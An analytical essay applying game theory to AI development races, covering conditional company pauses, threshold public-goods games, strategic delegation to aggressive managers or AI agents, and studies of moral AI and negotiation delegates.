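All of these calculations treat the rival's choice as fixed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves its staff to safety work and products. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

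The stag hunt with L at 2.5 shows why this could matter. Suppose both firms are about to race and get −1.5 each, and B will stop with probability r if A stops first. If A stops for good, it gets 3 when B follows and −2.5 when B doesn't, so stopping is worthwhile only if r is above 2/11, about 18%. Now suppose A can resume after a failed pause and loses only 0.1 points from the delay. It gets 3 if B follows and −1.6 if B doesn't, so the pause is worthwhile if r is above about 2%.

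The size of r depends on which game B thinks it is in. If B sees a stag hunt and believes that A has really stopped, its best reply is to stop too. If B sees the original prisoner's dilemma, it will use the pause to get ahead. A can therefore learn something about B's payoffs by pausing briefly, and it loses fairly little by doing so. The pause is less useful if B needs many months to decide or if A loses its lead within weeks.

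Irving also warned that a conditional pause may be no easier to obtain than an unconditional one. A company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others are responding, which companies don't usually do. Irving would let the company define the pause in its own terms at first, because this disrupts its work less than a definition everyone must agree on. A pause defined this way is easier to begin, but rivals may find it harder to tell whether the company has stopped, which would lower r.

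### What the companies have done

OpenAI has already tried a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that the company was considering a slowdown and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rivals to join. In a later essay, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车*, OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September to improve safety and security, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It added that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards.

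Advising a player in a stag hunt is difficult because the right advice depends on p, the probability that the other player will cooperate. The first step of the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) could reduce this difficulty. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps, which limit the speed of progress itself, require agreement between companies and then between governments.

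Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Within hours, Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

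These steps show that companies will give something up without a binding agreement, which we would not expect in a simple prisoner's dilemma. But they may be giving up little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were better security and better alignment of Anthropic's own model. Such a delay could leave Anthropic better off even if no rival responded, so we can infer little from it about whether Anthropic would stop altogether if others did.

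Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company can thus be in a stag hunt with its domestic competitors while believing that it must race against a foreign state. Lifland wants the United States to test that belief by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

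## Many players: when one person's restraint makes a difference

Only a few companies compete to build the most capable AI, but thousands of firms and millions of workers decide how much of their own work to hand over to it. An advisor to one of these firms or workers has to ask whether one more participant's restraint would change anything.

### When every contribution helps a little

Suppose ten firms hire from the same pool of experts. If one firm keeps training people even though AI could do the trainees' work more cheaply, all ten can hire the experts it trains. Economists model such cases as a linear public goods game. Each of N players decides how many points to give to a common pot, and every point in the pot returns b points to each player, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives one point gets b back, while the group as a whole gets bN. If b is below 1 and bN is above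 1, giving lowers the giver's own total but raises the group's.

Let b be 0.3 and let each of the ten firms start with 10 points. If all give everything, each ends with 30. If nobody gives, each keeps its 10. A firm that gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends with 37, and a firm that gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 3. A firm loses 0.7 points for each point it gives, whatever the others do, so a loyal advisor must recommend giving nothing. With 1,000 firms, each point given would bring the group 300 points but still return only 0.3 to the giver, so the advice would be the same.

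### When the group needs enough contributors

In other cases, contributions produce no benefit unless there are enough of them. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied a game in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't. Everyone gets the benefit if the number of contributors reaches a threshold, and nobody gets it otherwise.

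A player is pivotal if the group succeeds with that player's contribution and fails without it. If the threshold is k, this happens when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. With fewer, the contribution is wasted, and with more, the group succeeds anyway. An advisor should therefore recommend contributing only if

chance of being pivotal × benefit to the principal > cost to the principal.

Suppose each contributor gives up 1 point and every player receives 5 points if the group succeeds. Contributing is then worthwhile if the chance of being pivotal is above 20%. Suppose also that each of the others contributes with probability 1/2. With ten players and a threshold of five, A is pivotal if exactly four of the other nine contribute. This happens in 126 of the 512 equally likely combinations of their choices, or about 25% of the time. Contributing therefore gains A an average of 1.23 points,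 more than the 1 point A gives up, so A's advisor should recommend it.

With 100 players and a threshold of 50, the chance that exactly 49 of the other 99 contribute is about 8%. A's expected return from contributing 1 point is now about 0.4 points, so A should not contribute. The chance is much smaller if the others are likely to miss the threshold by a wide margin. If each contributes with probability 0.4, it is 1.3%, and if each contributes with probability 0.3, it is about 1 in 46,000.

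These forecasts can turn out wrong because every advisor relies on them. If all ten advisors in the small group assume that the others are tossing coins, all ten recommend contributing, and five of the contributions are wasted. In Parfit's example of such waste, four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, but five stand on it. Each of the five can truthfully say that the miners would have survived without him.

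The forecast is correct for everyone if exactly five players contribute, since each contributor is then pivotal and nobody else needs to join. But there are 252 ways to choose the five, and every player would rather be one of the five who don't contribute. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose 1 point and gain nothing. All ten players could also contribute with the same probability, about 33% or 56%, which makes each player pivotal exactly 20% of the time. With 100 players, no common probability achieves this, since the chance of being pivotal never rises above 8%. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that such mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows large.

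They also studied a version with refunds, in which contributors get their contributions back if the group fails. A firm could create something similar by promising to hold back only if enough other firms do. In the group of 100, suppose each of the others contributes with probability 0.4. Without refunds, A loses 0.94 points on average by contributing. With refunds, A gives up the contribution only in the 3.5% of cases where the group succeeds, and gains 0.03 points on average by contributing. An advisor can therefore sometimes recommend restraint on the condition that enough others join, even when they would have to advise against unconditional restraint.

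### When one volunteer is enough

Suppose ten companies run the same software and discover a dangerous flaw in it. Any of them can give up 1 point to repair it for everyone, and the repair is worth 10 points to each. Diekmann (1985) introduced this kind of game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. It has no dominant strategy, because a company should make the repair if it expects nobody else to, but do nothing if it expects another company to make it.

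Let q be the probability that any one company does nothing, c the cost and U the benefit. A company that volunteers gets U − c. One that waits gets U unless the other N − 1 companies all wait too, so it can expect U(1 − q^(N−1)). Companies are willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires q^(N−1) = c/U. The probability that nobody acts is then

q^N = (c/U)^(N/(N−1)).

With two companies, each volunteers 90% of the time, and nobody acts 1% of the time. With ten, each volunteers only about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 8%, approaching 10% as the group grows further. Each company can expect 9 points in a group of any size, the same as it would get by making the repair itself, so the extra potential volunteers don't benefit it.

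Diekmann connects this to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility. *Let George Do It* presents the game as a simple model of the economist Mancur Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members need. Ten advisors can't solve the problem by explaining the payoffs, since every company already knows them. A public rota would work, because the company whose turn it was would know that nobody else would act.

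### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In the cases above, every player knows how many contributors are needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when players don't know. They found that fear of crossing a dangerous climate threshold could make people cooperate, even if nobody knew how bad the damage would be, but that cooperation collapsed when nobody knew where the threshold was.

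*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) reports an experiment with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in the others a computer drew it from a range centred on 150 after everyone had chosen. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

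An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w, and the group's total has reached that range. One more chip then has a 1/w chance of preventing the loss, so it saves its buyer €15/w on average. It is worth buying only if w is below 15.8. On this calculation, students should cooperate if the range is 145–155 but not if it is 140–160.

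| Threshold | Average saving to the buyer from one more chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, every group suffered the loss, except that one group in the widest range bought enough chips for a 7% chance of avoiding it.

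Even in the widest range, the students would have done better if they had all cooperated. Each had another €20 that couldn't be spent on chips, so each would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any. But a student who skipped the ten expensive chips would have saved €9.50 and raised the risk by only ten percentage points, which would have cost that student €1.50 on average. A loyal advisor would therefore have had to recommend skipping them.

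The students played only once, for modest sums, and even in the wider ranges they gave more than self-interest predicts, partly because the cheap chips cost so little. Still, doubling the width of the range from 10 to 20 chips was enough to end successful cooperation. In theory, according to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, even an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about the cost leads to underprovision for some probability distributions, and enough uncertainty always does.

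Perhaps scientists could narrow the range before it is too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of narrowing it with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

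Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain. Only four did so with the wide warning, and seven with the narrow one. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half, but with so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the narrow warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although that required just $22 from each player.

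The groups that stayed uncertain gave about $101 on average, but the researchers' model of self-interested players predicted about $11. People in these experiments seem to care about more than their own winnings, or to reason differently from the players in the model.

### Tiny chances of large effects

A small chance of being pivotal can matter a great deal to someone who cares about the whole group, even if it is far too small to interest a selfish player. Parfit applied this to voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate's victory was worth $1,000 to the average American, the voter's expected personal benefit from voting was a thousandth of a cent, while the expected benefit to all 200 million Americans combined was $2,000. Parfit concluded that concern for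 others could often justify such a vote, though self-interest could not.

Some philosophers had argued that people should ignore such small chances. Parfit replied that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If every reactor has many parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, there will soon be a catastrophe.

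In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) extended this reasoning to many other collective problems, such as overfishing and buying factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so one purchase leads to one extra chicken on average. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, the shopper shouldn't buy one, even though the purchase will probably make no difference.

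Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know more than Kagan's shopper. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. A buyer who knows all this can be almost certain that one purchase won't trigger the extra 5,000 shirts. The average effect of all purchases is therefore a poor guide to the expected effect of one. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food.

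Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. The customer knows how many shirts Richard usually sells and exactly when he will print more, but no shopper knows these things about the world's chicken farms, and even experts couldn't work them out. Hedden seems right about ordinary shoppers, but Budolfson's objection has more force for an advisor who is as well informed as anyone could be. As Hedden notes, the expected effect of an act usually shrinks as a person learns more about the thresholds and what others will do. The exception is the rare person who turns out to be exactly at a threshold.

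Kagan imagines a light at the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order for more chickens. A shopper who cares about chickens could buy one without worry whenever the light was green. The light works because shoppers come one at a time. Now suppose 100 firms choose at the same time whether to race, and at least 50 must hold back to prevent a disaster. If only 40 do, the advisor to each racing firm can truthfully say that restraint by that firm alone would have changed nothing, although ten more firms holding back could have prevented the disaster.

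In a similar case, where two people have settled on the worse of two ways to coordinate, Parfit held that each should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and should persuade the others if possible. This advice makes sense only if a realistic group could reach the threshold. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother often apply equally to a whole group. For example, if 500 more people bought Richard's T-shirts, he would still print 20,000.

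Some harms may have no threshold. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. No single switch seems to make the pain worse, but together they cause agony. Hedden answers that at least one switch must make the pain slightly worse, even if the victim can't tell which, because the pain could not increase overall if it stayed exactly the same after every switch.

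### Does handing decisions to AI have a threshold?

Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss of control, which implies a point after which people could no longer regain it. Nobody knows how many handovers it would take to reach that point, or whether the number matters more than which decisions people hand over. Some of the harm may also be gradual, as in the linear game, with each handover leaving everyone slightly less able to manage without AI.

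Suppose that 100 firms each gain 1 point by handing over their decisions, and that each would lose 20 points if people lost control for good. Suppose also that the number of firms that must hold back to prevent this is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. However many others hold back, one more firm has a 1% chance of making the difference. By holding back, it avoids an average loss of 0.2 points but gives up 1 point, so racing is dominant. If all 100 firms race, each ends up 19 points worse off than if all had held back. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

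A loyal advisor could truthfully tell its principal all of this. If the principal cared about the other firms' losses as much as its own, the same 1% chance would be worth 20 points, and the advisor should recommend holding back.

One company's restraint is more likely to matter among the few at the front of the AI race. If all five must hold back to prevent a disaster, and each of the others does so with probability 0.9, a company has about a 66% chance of being pivotal. With 100 companies, the chance would be about 1 in 34,000. Some thresholds may also be local. A hospital that replaces its last doctor able to read scans without AI may lose that skill for years, and its managers can see how close they are to losing it. An honest advisor might well tell them to keep the doctor.

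Research into where the larger thresholds lie could also change the advice, but only if it was precise. Suppose researchers showed that the number of firms that must hold back is somewhere between 91 and 100 out of 100. A firm that expected at least 90 others to hold back would have a 10% chance of being pivotal, worth 2 points, and should join them. With these payoffs, no selfish firm would have a reason to hold back unless the range was narrower than 20 firms.

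## Why a loyal advisor may recommend an aggressive agent

So far, each advisor has recommended a move. But a firm can also hand the decision to an agent, such as a manager or an AI system, and ask its advisor which agent to choose. If rivals can see the agent, the firm may do better with one whose goals differ from its own, because rivals may behave differently when they face such an agent.

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose goals differ from one's own to change how rivals respond. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1960, giving the example of "the conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation". Enemies may doubt that a government would carry out a threat that would also hurt its own side, but they will believe the threat if the decision belongs to a commander who is known to want to carry it out.

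*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applies this idea to companies. Suppose B has a monopoly and A is thinking of entering its market, which is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight back. Once A has entered, B earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so A expects B to share and enters. But if B has visibly put a manager in charge who cares more about defending the market than about profit, A expects a fight and stays out, and B keeps its monopoly without having to fight.

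### The choice of agent as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose firms A and B sell the same service, and each decides how many units to supply. Each unit earns a profit of 100 minus the total the two firms supply. If A supplies a units and B supplies b, A earns a(100 − a − b), and its best reply to B is to supply (100 − b)/2. Each firm therefore supplies less when it expects its rival to supply more. If both maximise profit, each supplies 33⅓ units and earns 1,111.

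Now suppose A hires a manager and rewards sales as well as profit, so that the manager values each unit sold as if it brought in w extra points of profit. The manager supplies (100 + w − b)/2 units. B sees the contract and chooses its best reply. Solving the two equations gives

a = (100 + 2w)/3 and b = (100 − w)/3,

so A earns (100 + 2w)(100 − w)/9. This is highest when w is 25. A then supplies 50 units and earns 1,250, while B cuts back to 25 units and earns 625.

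B can hire an aggressive manager too. If B's bonus is v, A's best bonus is (100 − v)/4, and the same formula holds for B. Both owners therefore settle on a bonus of 20. Each firm supplies 40 units and earns 800.

| | B hires an ordinary manager | B hires an aggressive manager |
|---|---|---|
| A hires an ordinary manager | 1,111, 1,111 | 625, 1,250 |
| A hires an aggressive manager | 1,250, 625 | 800, 800 |

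Hiring an aggressive manager is dominant for A, which earns 1,250 rather than 1,111 if B's manager is ordinary, and 800 rather than 625 if B's manager is aggressive. The same is true for B, so two loyal advisors will both recommend aggressive managers. The choice of agent is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm earns 800 although each would have earned 1,111 if both had hired ordinary managers.

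Fanti, Gori and Sodini explain in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that Vickers, Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) all reached this result for two firms that choose quantities. Vickers considered a bonus for units sold, and the others a bonus for revenue. The firms lose but their customers gain, because the profit on each unit falls from 33⅓ to 20.

The dilemma can disappear if managers bargain over their own contracts. Fanti and colleagues found that owners may then prefer to keep managers focused on profit, depending on how much bargaining power the managers have and how similar the products are. Owners could not escape the dilemma this way with an AI agent that doesn't negotiate its own pay.

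The order of moves also matters. If A commits to a quantity first and B then responds, A earns 1,250 and B earns 625 when neither uses an aggressive manager. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) shows that delegation helps firms that move late and hurts those that move early. In this example, B's best bonus is 33⅓. A knows that B's manager will supply a lot whatever A does, so A supplies only 33⅓ units instead of 50. B's profit rises to 833 and A's falls to 556.

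An aggressive agent is useful only if rivals give way to it. In the original table with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always races doesn't help A, because A would race anyway and B won't hold back. But in chicken, B does better by giving way to an agent that is certain to race.

### Why rivals must see the agent's instructions

An aggressive agent that nobody knows about makes worse decisions for its owner. Suppose A gives its manager a bonus of 25 in secret. B still expects an ordinary manager and supplies 33⅓ units. A's manager supplies about 46, which is too many, so A earns 955 instead of 1,111.

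Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this point. Secret contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would make the agent act as the principal would, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same with and without agents. Katz added that these conditions usually fail in practice. When they fail, contract terms that a principal writes for another reason, such as sharing risk with the agent, may also serve as commitments.

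Rivals must also believe the instructions will stay fixed. Suppose B has seen the bonus and committed itself to 25 units. A could then secretly cancel the bonus, supply 37.5 units and earn 1,406 instead of 1,250. A loyal advisor would recommend this. But if B expects A to take this advice, B will supply 33⅓ units from the start, and the contract will not help A. A therefore benefits from an aggressive agent only if A gives up the ability to follow such advice later. This may be difficult with an AI agent whose owner can rewrite its instructions in seconds.

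Hiring an agent can sometimes help a principal even when rivals can see only that the agent was hired, not the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) give an example in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* in which A makes B a single offer. A low offer gives A $5 and B $1, while a high offer gives A $1 and B $5. If B refuses, neither gets anything. B would accept the low offer, so A makes it.

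Suppose B can hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If A sees this contract, it makes the high offer, and B gains as long as the agent costs less than $4 in total. If A sees only that B has hired someone, A may reason that B wouldn't pay an agent to accept a low offer B could have accepted for nothing. A then concludes that the agent is tough and still makes the high offer. In another equilibrium, A assumes that any agent would be weak and B never hires one, but Koçkesen and Ok consider this implausible. They studied cases in which only one side can hire an agent, so their result doesn't cover cases in which both firms can.

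### When a gentler agent is better

The advice reverses when firms compete on price. A firm that expects its rival to supply more will supply less, but it will usually raise its price if it expects its rival to do the same. An owner therefore wants a manager who visibly avoids price cuts, because the rival will respond by raising its own price. Sklivas found that delegation makes price-setting firms behave more like colluding firms and quantity-setting firms more like perfect competitors.

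*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) studies managers who care about the rival's profit as well as their own firm's. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 100 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. With managers who care only about their own firm's profit, each firm charges about 67 and earns 4,444. If A alone hires a manager who also values the rival's profit, A earns 4,464 and B earns 4,605. If both firms do, each charges 75 and earns 4,688. Hiring such a manager is dominant here too, but it leaves both firms better off. At the equilibrium, each owner wants a manager who gives the rival's profit a third as much weight as the firm's own.

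If the same two firms choose quantities instead of prices, each owner wants a manager who subtracts a fifth of the rival's profit from their own firm's profit when judging an outcome. Each firm's profit then falls from 4,800 to 4,688, the same as it earns with gentle managers under price competition. Miller and Pazgal proved that delegation leads to the same prices and quantities under both kinds of competition if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives.

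An advisor therefore needs to know whether rivals will retreat from an aggressive agent or match it. A firm may build fewer data centres if it sees its rival build enough to serve most customers, but it may hurry to release a new model if it sees its rival hurrying. In the stag hunt described earlier, where each firm loses 2.5 points if either races, A should choose an agent that B can see must hold back. B then does best by holding back too, and each firm gets 3 points instead of −1.5.

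In the original prisoner's dilemma, such an agent would leave A with 0, because B would race. A would do better to publish an instruction to hold back if B's agent has the same instruction and to race otherwise. If B copies it, both get 3. If B's agent has any other instruction, A's agent races, so A does as well as it would have by racing unconditionally. A loyal advisor should recommend this instruction if both firms can commit their agents to instructions and check each other's.

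In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that when contracts are common knowledge, suitable ones can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium in which every player's plan remains best at each later stage. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The ability to commit that produced 800 each can therefore also support cooperation.

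But it doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines firms that choose quantities and can revise their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge. The owners can then coordinate on many outcomes, all at least as profitable as the one they reach when they can't revise the contracts. In the example above, these outcomes range from 800 each to 1,250 each. The firms earn 1,250 each if each supplies only 25 units. Customers would pay more in that case, so cooperation between agents isn't always good for everyone else.

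### Aligned agents can still fail to cooperate

AI researchers have begun to study similar problems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a delegation game as one in which each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and an agent's preferences may differ from its principal's. The paper separates control (how well each agent serves its own principal) from cooperation (how well the agents work together). Either can fail because the parties want different things or because the agents lack ability.

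In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 points and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 points to congestion. Each car still does better on the motorway, whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points, although they would average 4 if one took the beach road.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the outcome can be much worse than this, even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always chooses its best reply. To measure the loss, they take the gap between the best possible average payoff and the average at equilibrium. They divide it by the gap between the average if every principal got its favourite outcome and the average if every principal got its worst. In the running example, the loss is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 40%. With payoffs of 100, 99, 1 and 0 instead, it would be 98%, and other payoffs can bring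 it arbitrarily close to 100%.

They also derive a three-part upper limit on the principals' loss. The first part grows as agents become less aligned with their principals, and the second grows as agents make more mistakes or cooperate less well. The third can arise when the agents' joint choices give some principals more weight than others. In computer experiments with random games of about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than ability. They attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games.

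This framework takes the agents as given and doesn't focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. Strategic delegation shows why that response matters. An aggressive manager is less aligned with A than an ordinary one, but if B's manager is ordinary, A earns 1,250 with the aggressive manager and 1,111 with an ordinary one. Even if engineers could align an AI agent perfectly, a firm might order one that visibly cares more about market share than the firm does.

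### The model of a moral AI

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, consider the opposite choice. People in their model can use either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. When two people meet, each chooses an AI, sees the other's choice and then plays a prisoner's dilemma. Their illustration uses the same payoffs as the running example.

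Some people in the model are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get 3 extra points of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. They prefer cooperating with a cooperator, which gives them 6 points, to exploiting one, which gives them 5, but they don't want to be exploited. Nobody can see which type another person is.

Without AI, a conditional cooperator is willing to cooperate only if the other person is at least 50% likely to do so. If only a third of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. Someone who uses the moral AI visibly gives up the option to defect, so other conditional cooperators will cooperate with that person. In equilibrium, 60% of conditional cooperators, or a fifth of the population, choose the moral AI.

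But selfish people can also see who uses the moral AI, so they defect against its users and get 5 points each time. Leaving out the extra satisfaction, moral-AI users now get 1 point on average, conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI get 1.4, and selfish people get 1.8. A loyal advisor to a selfish person would never recommend the moral AI.

Ao and Wu then assume that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators become rarer, so fewer people want the moral AI. Once conditional cooperators make up only a sixth of the population, nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at a third, because both types would have earned 1.

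This erosion depends on people being able to see which AI others use. If they can see it only half the time, people stop using the moral AI when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population, so fewer conditional cooperators disappear. Current technology offers only partial visibility. The Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, gives each agent a card that lists its provider and capabilities but doesn't certify what it will refuse to do.

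Occasional failures of the moral AI have the opposite effect. If its users are free to defect 10% of the time, they retain most of the trust that comes from using it and can sometimes exploit others. People then keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5% of the population, slightly below a sixth.

A right to refuse can prevent the erosion altogether. Suppose people can walk away after seeing the other person's AI, and that walking away is worth less than the 3 points from joint cooperation. Then in one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even a selfish person should use it, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. Refusal is also more practical between trading partners than between rivals, since A can't stop B from competing with it.

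Experiments support part of this mechanism. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reviews studies in which people cooperated less with AI agents than with other people and were keen to exploit agents they assumed to be cooperative. The model assumes that selfish people then become more common, which may not hold where people learn their values from family or law as well as from success.

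### Advisors, coaches and delegates in a negotiation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want to hand decisions to an AI. The 243 participants bargained in groups of three by trading coloured chips. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not to the others. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined.

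Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted without asking for approval. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the advisor for future games, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

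Only the delegate seemed to help the groups. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the maximum possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. A difference as large as the delegate's would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for the three comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

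Zhu and colleagues think the advisor helped less because people filtered its advice. Players with an advisor used it for only 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the offers it suggested, more often making the trades smaller than larger. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took more than ten seconds to respond and players with an advisor or coach then had to consider its answer within a one-minute turn.

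The experiment provides little evidence about whether aggressive agents benefit their users. Players didn't know whether the others were using AI, so nobody could give way to a delegate or retaliate against it. Trades also needed both sides' consent, whereas a firm can race without its rival's. But the preference for advisors over delegates matters for strategic delegation. A firm that keeps the final say over its AI can still change course, so its rivals have less reason to believe that an aggressive AI will carry out its threats.

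## When accurate information speeds up or slows down a race

A loyal advisor supplies facts as well as recommendations. Free and accurate facts can't hurt a person who decides alone, because they can ignore any that are useless. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) recounts the statistician David Blackwell's proof that adding noise to an observation never raises the payoff a lone decision-maker can expect.

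This reassurance fails when a player has rivals, because what the player knows may change how they act. In the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities, B's profit falls from 1,111 to 625 if B sees A's choice before making its own. B would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but A knows that B's best reply to a larger supply is to cut back, so A supplies more.

Information can also hurt everyone. Suppose frost will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Both would rather have half a crop for certain than an even chance of a whole crop or nothing, so they agree to share. If a forecaster announces in advance whose crop will die, the lucky farmer refuses to share. Before the announcement, then, each farmer faces an even chance of ending up with nothing, and both would vote to silence the forecaster. Yet a loyal advisor who knew whose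 crop would die would have to tell its own farmer.

Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer showed that a person who alone knows the future can make large profits by trading at the old prices. If everyone knows it, prices adjust at once, and the knowledge is worthless to a community that can only trade what it already has. The knowledge becomes valuable if people can still change what they produce.

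### Learning how dangerous the race is

Firms in an AI race can also change what they do, so the truth about the danger may help them. In the earlier version where one racer creates the whole risk, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected accident loss L is below 2 and in a stag hunt if it is above 2. Suppose both firms think L is 1, but it is really 2.5. Both race, and each gets −1.5 on average. If their advisors tell them the real figure, both can hold back and get 3, provided each thinks the other is at least two thirds likely to hold back.

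Learning that L is lower than believed can end restraint. Suppose both firms hold back because they think L is 2.5, then learn that it is only 1. Each can now get 4 by racing alone, so both race and each gets 0 instead of 3. Learning that L is 0.5 rather than 1.5 changes nothing, because racing was already dominant. Within the stag hunt, a larger L can still matter because it lowers how much each firm must trust the other in order to hold back.

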